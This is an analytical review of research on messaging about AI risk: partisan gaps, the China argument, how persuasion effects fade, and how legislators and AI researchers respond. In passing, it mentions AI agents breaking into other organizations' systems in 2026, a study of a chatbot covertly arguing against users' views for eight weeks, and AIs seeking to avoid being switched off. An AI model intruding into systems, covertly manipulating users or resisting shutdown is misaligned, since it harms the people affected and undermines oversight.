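Many Republicans support particular safeguards, but Republicans are less likely than Democrats to say that the government has regulated AI too little. A campaigner who asks for safety testing can therefore expect more agreement across parties than one who asks for "more regulation". That agreement might shrink once a bill names an agency and sets penalties, but some of it remains after people hear a counterargument. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties supported five AI proposals in Congress, although respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

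The party gap also depends on the harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the environment over the next ten years. For jobs, the figures were 66% and 50%. The parties were closer on children's safety online (66% and 57%) and on privacy (74% and 65%). A message about children starts from more agreement between the parties than one about electricity use, though that doesn't mean the electricity message would push them further apart.

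### Do messages widen the gap?

Opinion can change a great deal without the parties moving apart. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap went from 18 points to 15. We can't tell from the surveys whether a message, a proposed data center or a higher electricity bill caused the increase.

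A message polarizes only if it affects Democrats and Republicans differently, and it takes a very large randomized experiment to conclude that it doesn't.

Battiston and colleagues tested optimistic, balanced and pessimistic statements about AI on 11,418 people in three countries. They found no significant differences by political ideology in the statements' effects. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points overall. If the sample were split evenly between left and right, the margin of error for a difference between the two sides in that effect would be about 5 points, or about 8 points among the 3,979 Americans alone. They could therefore have missed a moderate difference between American liberals and conservatives.

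The article also says that political statements about AI reduce polarization, but it measures this by which petition people choose, not by the gap between parties. Respondents could offer to sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition. Among those willing to sign one, the share choosing the balanced petition rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced statement. The share did not change after the pessimistic statement, which most resembles a risk warning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that warnings reduce polarization, though it gives no sign that they widen the gap between left and right.

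The statements came from a fictitious politician, so respondents had no real leader to follow or oppose, as they usually would in an actual campaign. There are hints that the parties can react differently to the same words. Conservatives in the Engagious groups rejected company heads' warnings, and some Republicans liked nuclear power more after Boscarino's reminders of accidents. But the first result comes from small focus groups and the second isn't about AI.

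### Adding a party's name

Experiments that attach a party's or politician's name to an AI policy are hard to find. A simple one would ask all respondents whether they support mandatory safety testing, but first tell half of them that Trump supports it. If this raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats, his name would have divided them over a policy that equal shares of both parties supported in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

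The nearest published test looked at the question from the other side. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of the following positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate:

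- AI companies should be legally liable for harms to children.
- States should have less power to regulate AI.
- Power plants for AI data centers should get permits faster.

Each candidate's party and position on liability were randomly assigned. Support for liability helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who would hold companies liable, and Kamala Harris voters strongly favored Democrats who would.

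Republicans were divided over limiting state AI laws. Nationally, Republican-aligned voters were roughly neutral about candidates who supported limits. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they opposed Republican candidates who supported limits, but in the states where he did worst, they favored such candidates. This result is less certain than the one on liability. Dividing the sample by position, candidate's party, voter's party and type of state produces 36 groups averaging about 170 people each, and some are likely to look unusual by chance. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, also opposes federal limits on state AI laws.

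The experiment shows how a position affects a candidate's appeal. It doesn't show how attaching a party label to a position affects support for it. Toscano and Stone also warn against taking what people say about changing their vote too literally. Still, the liability result is mildly encouraging for campaigners who worry about polarization, because Trump voters did not seem to mind a Republican supporting strict rules for AI companies, at least when the rules protected children.

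*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether people discount bad news about their own side by telling some respondents that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters and telling others the same about Republicans. Learning about the deception increased support for stricter AI rules but did not significantly reduce the favorability of the party responsible. In one group of 1,477 people who mostly liked Republicans and disliked Democrats, about 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being.

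A newer experiment may help explain when people treat AI as a matter of group loyalty. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a plan to have some participants reflect on their economic group and others on their cultural group. Everyone then divides $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI. The registration gives an end date of 1 November 2026 but no results. With 600 to 800 participants, the study could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two of its experimental groups. A difference in how an exercise affects people with different identities would have to be about twice that size to be detected reliably.

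### The China frame

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. The argument might divide the parties because Trump uses it and because Republicans are already more supportive of measures that mention national security.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts believed such a race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read an article that urged heavy investment to stay ahead, and others read one of two articles warning that the race could end in a catastrophic war. None of the articles significantly changed support for investing more in military AI, but the warning that quoted Elon Musk made people more willing to cooperate with China, even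 if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it took place years before ChatGPT and Musk has since become a partisan figure. Quoting him today might divide people by party, which it did not do in the experiment.

More recent polls have asked people to choose between safety and the lead over China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if that meant giving up the lead. Republicans opposed regulation more than Democrats and independents did, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it. The polling firm, Change Research, published no percentages with this summary.

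In March 2025, the same firm asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party preferred the stricter rules. Swartz doesn't claim a Republican majority for 2026. Republican support may have slipped, or the mention of China may have made some Republicans hesitate. The two questions differed in both date and wording, so the surveys can't separate these explanations.

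Other wording can make the public look more divided. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Many, particularly Trump voters, also wanted to keep the lead over China and other countries. A forced choice can show that the parties disagree when China comes up, but not that China caused the disagreement, so the poll doesn't support the headline's claim that fears about China drive polarization.

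When people rate the aims separately, competing with China matters less to them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. To measure the effect of the China argument, a pollster could ask everyone about the same safety law and add the words "even if China takes the lead" for a random half. If the added words lowered support by 15 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats, they would have widened Democrats' existing lead in support by 10 points.

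Toscano and Stone tested anonymous quotes on voters, including one similar to the China argument. In it, David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, called for doing everything possible to help American companies win and for removing "a lot of red tape". 35% of voters agreed and 21% disagreed. Another quote, in which the investor Marc Andreessen called developing AI a moral obligation, drew 32% agreement and 31% disagreement. Toscano and Stone describe the Andreessen quote as polarizing, but a nearly even split in the whole sample doesn't show that voters divided by party.

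### What could turn AI into a party issue?

Party positions on AI have already shifted once. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, recounts that Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey found Democrats more supportive of developing AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which describes a daily tracking survey, reports that average support has been higher among Republicans since December 2024, the month after Trump's party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. Axios reported a similar pattern in May 2026, with 44% of Republicans saying their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

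The timing fits that explanation, but other things changed too. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages (40% versus 32%), which could lower their support regardless of who was president.

Polls don't yet show a clear advantage for either party on AI. On 15 September 2026, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle it. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

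In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The center's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the full results show a gap of 66 points on the cost of prescription drugs. On the other six issues, the gap ran from 74 to 79 points. On AI, 24% of people thought the two would have done about the same, the highest share for any issue. Still, asking people to compare two politicians produced a far larger gap than asking about a safeguard.

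Trump is the person most able to give Republicans a party position, but his statements on AI in the autumn of 2026 were mixed. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

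There is little sign that the "hoax" remark immediately turned Republicans against AI safety. In the *Trump and AI* poll, which began the next day, 73% of Republicans prioritized safety in AI and 18% innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. But many people had probably not heard the remark, and the poll had no earlier round for comparison. Republicans also had less settled views on Trump's AI policy than on his presidency. While 77% approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure.

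Those unsure Republicans could follow Trump if he settled on one position, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. If he consistently attacked "AI doomers", believing in the risk might become a sign of being a Democrat. If he steadily supported guardrails, Republicans could become more accepting of safety rules, though some Democrats might then distrust the rules. As long as he alternates between warning about guardrails and promising them, his supporters can find a statement to back either view.

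Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that could make a new issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to. For example, a bill about biased algorithms could become part of the parties' fight over race and policing, while a bill about insurance software might not. Cooperation was common in the early years but became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals grew stricter. The case studies make this account plausible, but they don't test how ordinary voters respond to a message.

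The account suggests that whether a warning divides people by party may depend as much on the proposed remedy and the speaker as on the danger. A warning about loss of control could support safety testing, on which the parties agree, or a large new federal agency, on which they might not. Campaign spending could also divide voters by showing them which side their party is on. Money from AI companies would probably divide the parties more if it went mainly to one of them. If companies and their critics backed candidates in both parties, the sharper conflicts might be in primaries, as Toscano and Stone's results for Republican states suggest.

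Messages built to win votes for one party carry the most obvious risk of dividing people by party, because they teach people to connect AI with that party. Blue Rose Research chose its populist videos for their ability to raise support for Democrats. A video could do that and also turn Republicans against rules they would otherwise accept, and a test that measures only the vote would not detect this. The populist theme need not be limited to Democrats, though. Distrust of big technology companies runs across party lines, according to Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, and Senator Hawley, a Republican, attacks those companies in much the same way.

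Such campaigns may not work well. Battiston and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sophie Borwein and others, in which candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when job losses came from automation and AI than when they came from offshoring. They suggest that politicians have avoided taking strong positions on AI partly because most voters hold moderate views and nobody knows who will lose from the technology in the long run.

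Borwein and her colleagues are less confident that AI will stay out of party politics. Their survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, described by Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, sorted people into four groups by what they expected AI to do to prices, jobs and wages. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs correlated with existing political preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit the divisions. But the survey was conducted in November 2023, according to Caltech. A single survey can show that beliefs differed by party at that time, but not that the parties were moving apart or that any message had divided them.

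## How long do the effects last?

A change of opinion helps a campaign only if it lasts until people vote or call their legislator. No published test of an AI risk message appears to have included a follow-up survey days or weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the effects described so far remained. Experiments on other political subjects give a rough idea, and in one of the largest, about a seventh of the effect was left after most of a year.

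### The claim that half the effect lasts

The Existential Risk Observatory did not investigate how long the effect lasted in its December 2022 study on AI, but it wrote that, according to previous research, about half of such effects persist.

That figure probably comes from research on newspaper opinion pieces. In an earlier progress report, *Existential Risk Observatory results and 2022 targets*, the group wrote that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last. It didn't say for how long, and ten days would mean something very different from a year.

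The Observatory's second study, in April 2023, also measured only short-term effects. Its director has since cited an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22%, the share of people whose minds an article or video permanently changed. That figure appears to rest on the same assumption that half the effect lasts, not on a measurement of lasting effects.

### Persuasion on other subjects

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for much longer. Participants recruited through Prolific discussed British policy proposals by text with either an AI system or a human. The human partners included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

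In September 2026, the researchers went back to the participants, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again. For half of them, at least ten months had passed. The table shows the effects compared with the control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Persuader | Effect right afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
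| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The share retained is the later effect divided by the first. For AI, the rounded figures give 1.9 / 12.9, or just under 15%, and the published 14% presumably comes from unrounded figures. Dividing the ends of the later effect's interval by 12.9 gives a range of about 3% to 26%. For human persuaders, the range is from below zero to 26%. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans at the later date, but the data don't show that it retained a larger share of its initial effect.

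Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up. However, participants who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, so differences in who came back probably don't explain the gap between the two groups.

Effects on behavior disappeared faster than that, or at least became too small to detect. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1, and neither conversation measurably changed how much they gave. A campaign that wants signatures or phone calls should therefore probably ask for them while people still have the message in mind.

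*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with the model GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, less than 0.1% would remain after ten months. In the later study, 14% remained, which suggests that most of the loss comes early and the rest of the effect fades slowly. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and issues.

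Two other experiments found effects that lasted for weeks. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points and that the effects persisted for one month. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident. If that also holds for AI risk, it may be easier to weaken someone's confidence that AI is safe than to strengthen someone's existing worries.

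A later survey can also help separate real changes of mind from demand effects. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to give the same answer months later. Such a follow-up would be a useful check on studies such as the Observatory's and the one at Harvard.

### What might remain of an AI risk message

Suppose a warning about AI raises support for mandatory safety testing from 60% to 66% on the day people read it, and that this effect fades as the effects did in Hackenburg's two studies.

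| Time since reading | Share of the effect left | Support for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 100% | 66% |
| One month | 36% to 42% | 62.2% to 62.5% |
| About ten months | 14% (range 3% to 26%) | 60.8% (range 60.2% to 61.6%) |

Out of every 1,000 readers, the warning would add 60 supporters at first, but that gain would shrink to about 8 after ten months. The smaller gain could still matter in a close vote if the campaign reached enough people cheaply.

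The effect of a real AI warning might fade faster than that of a 14-minute conversation, because reading five headlines takes much less thought, and opinions that people form with little thought tend to be less stable. But it might also last longer, because someone who hears for the first time how humans could lose control of AI may remember the argument, and later news may remind them of it. Nobody has measured which of these matters more.

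The smaller the remaining effect, the more participants are needed to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the original 6-point effect, a researcher would need about 1,000 people in each group. For the 2.3 points left after a month, it would take about 7,000 per group, and for the 0.8 points left after ten months, more than 50,000. Also asking people's opinions before the message would reduce these numbers considerably. Researchers can invite the same Prolific participants back, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, so a one-month follow-up of an AI risk experiment is quite feasible.

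### Repeating the message

Campaigns rarely rely on one exposure, and repetition could renew an effect before it disappears. Suppose the same imaginary warning reaches people once a month, adds 6 points each time, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. Eventually, the total would rise to 10 points after each warning (6 + 2.4 + 0.96 and so on) and fall to 4 before the next one.

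This calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes the tenth warning works as well as the first. At the Harvard event, people who already knew a lot about the subject changed their estimates less than newcomers did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future studies test repeated conversations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the closest experiment on repetition, found that repeated covert persuasion by a chatbot did little to change people's views. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

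Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The experiment doesn't show that the effects of an open conversation last longer, since the 21 points don't measure what remained weeks later. It also doesn't show that repetition is useless, because the covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring up the policy and argued against what they already believed. An AI safety campaign can raise its subject openly, and much of its audience is already uneasy about AI.

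Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots can persuade people in daily life, where people can choose not to debate them. Tests of AI warnings have the same weakness. A real campaign could lose most of the measured effect because people ignore the message, even before the effect on those who read it starts to fade.

### Is the public becoming more aware?

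Polls repeated over several years can show whether public opinion slips back, though not how long the effect of one message lasts. So far, opinion has not slipped back. The longest series on extinction awareness that covers the period since ChatGPT's release comes from the Observatory, which asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as "aware" if they mention AI, robots or computers.

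*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, which followed a summer of news about rogue AI agents. If the last two surveys each had 300 respondents, the 95% interval for the 10-point rise between them is about 3 to 17 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The Observatory also suggests that awareness is rising faster than before, which it rightly calls more speculative.

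"Aware" is a misleading word for what the question measures. Someone who knows the argument that AI could cause extinction but considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely causes would count as unaware. Readers raised this objection to the previous survey in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The author replied that it probably made little difference, because few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction.

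But the question asks everyone for three events, whether or not they worry about them. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that when YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes from a list in 2023, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and about 17% AI or robots. AI competes with other risks for a place in the top three, so it could also move up simply because people think less about pandemics than they did in 2022.

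The Observatory's headline about "the US public" is also too broad, because the respondents came from Prolific, whose users lean liberal. YouGov found that worry had risen mainly among liberals, so the series may exaggerate the national increase. The Observatory says that the 34% isn't very meaningful alone. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact percentages.

In two national polls, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in early 2023. The extinction statement came later, in May 2023, so it can't have caused that increase, although earlier warnings may have contributed.

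The search data that Trippenbach and colleagues cite are weak evidence of how long the statement's effect lasted, because searches mainly measure curiosity. A person who read the statement, believed it and stayed worried for three years would not have needed to keep searching for the phrase.

### What canvassers heard in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a volunteer canvassing for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, reported that voters were surprisingly open to talking about existential risk from AI, and thought this had changed within the previous six months. The volunteer had canvassed for various campaigns since 2020, for about 160 hours in total, and had never seen an issue get such a response. About 90% of the voters they spoke to stayed for the full conversation about AI.

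Readers of the report doubted that these voters were talking about extinction. The volunteer had used phrases such as "we could lose control over it", and one reader argued that most people take this to mean that companies and governments control AI and ordinary people don't. The volunteer replied that the conversations were about failing to control AI, but admitted not asking voters to agree that extinction worried them more than unemployment. The volunteer also said that other volunteers had similar conversations but, as far as the volunteer knew, didn't explicitly discuss existential risk.

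The volunteer's report is also weak evidence of a change over time, because it doesn't describe making the same pitch to similar voters six months earlier, and most of the people the volunteer spoke with had stopped to read a campaign flyer. The report suggests that some voters will discuss losing control of AI with a stranger on the street, which no survey experiment has tested.

### Messages, events and people's own use of AI

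Campaigners can't tell from rising awareness whether their messages worked, because too much else happened at the same time. Between 2022 and 2026, ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of millions of people started using AI, employers began to replace some workers with it, and AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026, but it has no comparison group of Americans who weren't exposed to them.

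Events and messages are also hard to separate in principle. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, journalists report it, campaigners cite it and politicians respond. A person who becomes worried that week may have reacted to the incident, to a campaigner's interpretation of it or to a friend who had heard both.

News coverage may have more lasting effects than a single message because it brings new facts, reaches people who would never read a campaign leaflet and gives them something to discuss. Nobody appears to have tested this in a randomized experiment on AI risk. A real incident impressed conservatives in the dial tests, but those tests measured only their reactions during the session.

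A campaign could measure how long its effects last by randomly choosing which cities receive its advertisements and surveying residents of all the cities every month. National news and new AI products would reach both groups of cities, so a difference that remained after the advertisements stopped would probably be due to the campaign. It would need many cities, because a local event such as a dispute over a data center could easily distort a comparison between two or three.

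The effects of personal experience might last longer still, because people who use AI at work encounter it every day. But using AI doesn't necessarily make people more afraid of it. In a 2023 experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, a single session with ChatGPT did not. Researchers have yet to randomly assign people to use current AI agents for months and then ask them about the risks.

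## Do the same messages persuade legislators and AI researchers?

Almost all the participants in the experiments so far were ordinary members of the public, so there is much less evidence about legislators and AI researchers. Legislators write the laws on AI and researchers build it, so persuading a few hundred of them could matter more to a campaign than persuading thousands of voters. State legislators showed as much interest in stories about AI as in expert information, but the experiment did not measure whether either changed their minds. Experts who already had a firm view on extinction mostly kept it, even after weeks of argument.

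### Stories and fact sheets for legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to randomly send each legislator one of six emails. Every email included an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators. Some emails told a story, and others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

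The emails also framed AI differently. Some stressed its economic and geopolitical effects, such as competition between the United States and China. Others stressed its social and ethical effects, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 30% higher among legislators who received a story than in the control group, and expert information worked about as well. The economic and social frames did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

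The 30% is a relative increase. If 10% of the control group had engaged, for example, 13% of the legislators who were sent stories would have done so. With a third of the legislators receiving each type of email, the margin of error for the difference between stories and expert information would then be about 2 points, more than half of the 3-point effect. So although the experiment found no difference between the two, one could still be noticeably better than the other.

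Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but they measured engagement rather than agreement. A legislator might click on the Williams story because they want to restrict facial recognition or to defend it against critics, and a staff member might click on it for them. The link in the control email was also less enticing, since it went to an organization's website. To find out whether the stories persuaded anyone, the researchers would have had to ask legislators about a bill afterwards or check who co-sponsored it.

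The emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the published examples don't include a warning about extinction, so the results provide little evidence of how legislators would respond to one today. They do suggest that campaigners don't have to choose between stories and facts to get a legislator's attention.

### Agreement on the danger, less on the remedy

Schiff and Schiff then invited the same legislators to take a survey, which they analyzed with Robin Jacobson. Only 129 offices took part, about 2% of those invited. Among respondents, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than not too difficult to address. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the sample is large enough to show that the parties disagreed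 about regulation, but too small to establish that they agreed about the risks.

Two larger surveys of local officials had a similar result. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. The table shows the share who thought the government should regulate AI.

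| Local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap halved because support rose much faster among Republicans, though support among Democrats had less room to rise. If each party had about 200 respondents in each survey, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 12 points, so the gap probably did narrow. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-term impact. In 2022, 37% expected its overall impact up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one.

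These surveys can't show what changed officials' minds. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but acknowledge that other influences may have mattered. The second survey, in May and June 2023, also overlapped with the publication of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Still, a large rise in concern about AI did not push the parties apart on regulation, which might have happened if Republicans had seen the subject as a Democratic cause. Support varied widely by policy. While 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, 58% rejected a universal basic income.

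An Idaho bill won broader support in 2019 after the argument for it shifted from racial bias to transparency. The bill concerned algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, supporters first argued that these tools could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was speculative or did not exist. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued that the public should at least be able to see how the tools worked. The bill had narrowly passed its committee, but it passed unanimously after supporters amended it to focus on transparency.

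The new frame may have helped, but the amendment also removed a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias. Some legislators may have supported the final bill because it was less strict.

### What AI researchers like to read

AI researchers seem less worried than the public to begin with. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered American voters to rate 18 risks from AI. Voters considered the risks more likely and more harmful, and were keener to slow AI development. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely but more harmful than economic or ethical ones. The survey team had emailed 8,000 experts, so those who replied may not be typical.

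In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductory articles and talks on AI safety to about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences. The participants rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The participants' favorite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Participants generally preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to philosophical arguments. They complained about speculation and the emphasis on fear and extinction, and asked for empirical evidence.

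This was a small pilot study, and one of the eight items was Gates's own talk, which came second. Everyone received the items in the same order, so an early one could have affected the ratings of later ones. More importantly, Gates and Burns didn't measure whether any of the items changed people's views on extinction. One reader pointed out that the popular items were less direct about extinction than the unpopular ones. Researchers may have liked the popular items because they could agree with them while accepting less. If so, a better-liked article could persuade fewer people of the risk. The AI Impacts poll had a similar problem with its argument about music, which participants found compelling although it gave them no reason to fear AI.

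A repeat of the study could also find that different material works best. In 2022, a researcher could fairly complain that warnings about uncontrolled AI were speculative, but as of late 2026 there are real incidents to discuss.

### Two views of AI among experts

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. Experts who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

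The division is less sharp than the labels suggest. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both views. A campaigner who wants researchers to take safety seriously may not need to convince them that catastrophe is likely.

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind the warnings. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. (The 21% described in Field's abstract as having heard of it are those who knew at least a fair amount about it.) The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

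The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Some of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know these terms because of their work and may have chosen that work because they were worried, so their concern may have come before their knowledge.

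In part of the survey, Field randomly assigned experts to read one of three warnings or a neutral article. The comparison could have separated these explanations, but no passage had a clear effect. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A survey of that size could easily miss a difference between a warning and the neutral article as large as the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi found among the public, so the result doesn't show that experts are harder to persuade.

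### Eight weeks of argument

A few minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that gave people much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI.

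Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
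| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

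The gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate only partly explains that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One who went from 60% to 30% cited "a public statement by most of the leading figures", probably the extinction statement, which came out the day before the project ended. That warning seems to have reassured this already worried participant by showing that others were paying attention.

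Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. The group's mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, but the median rose.

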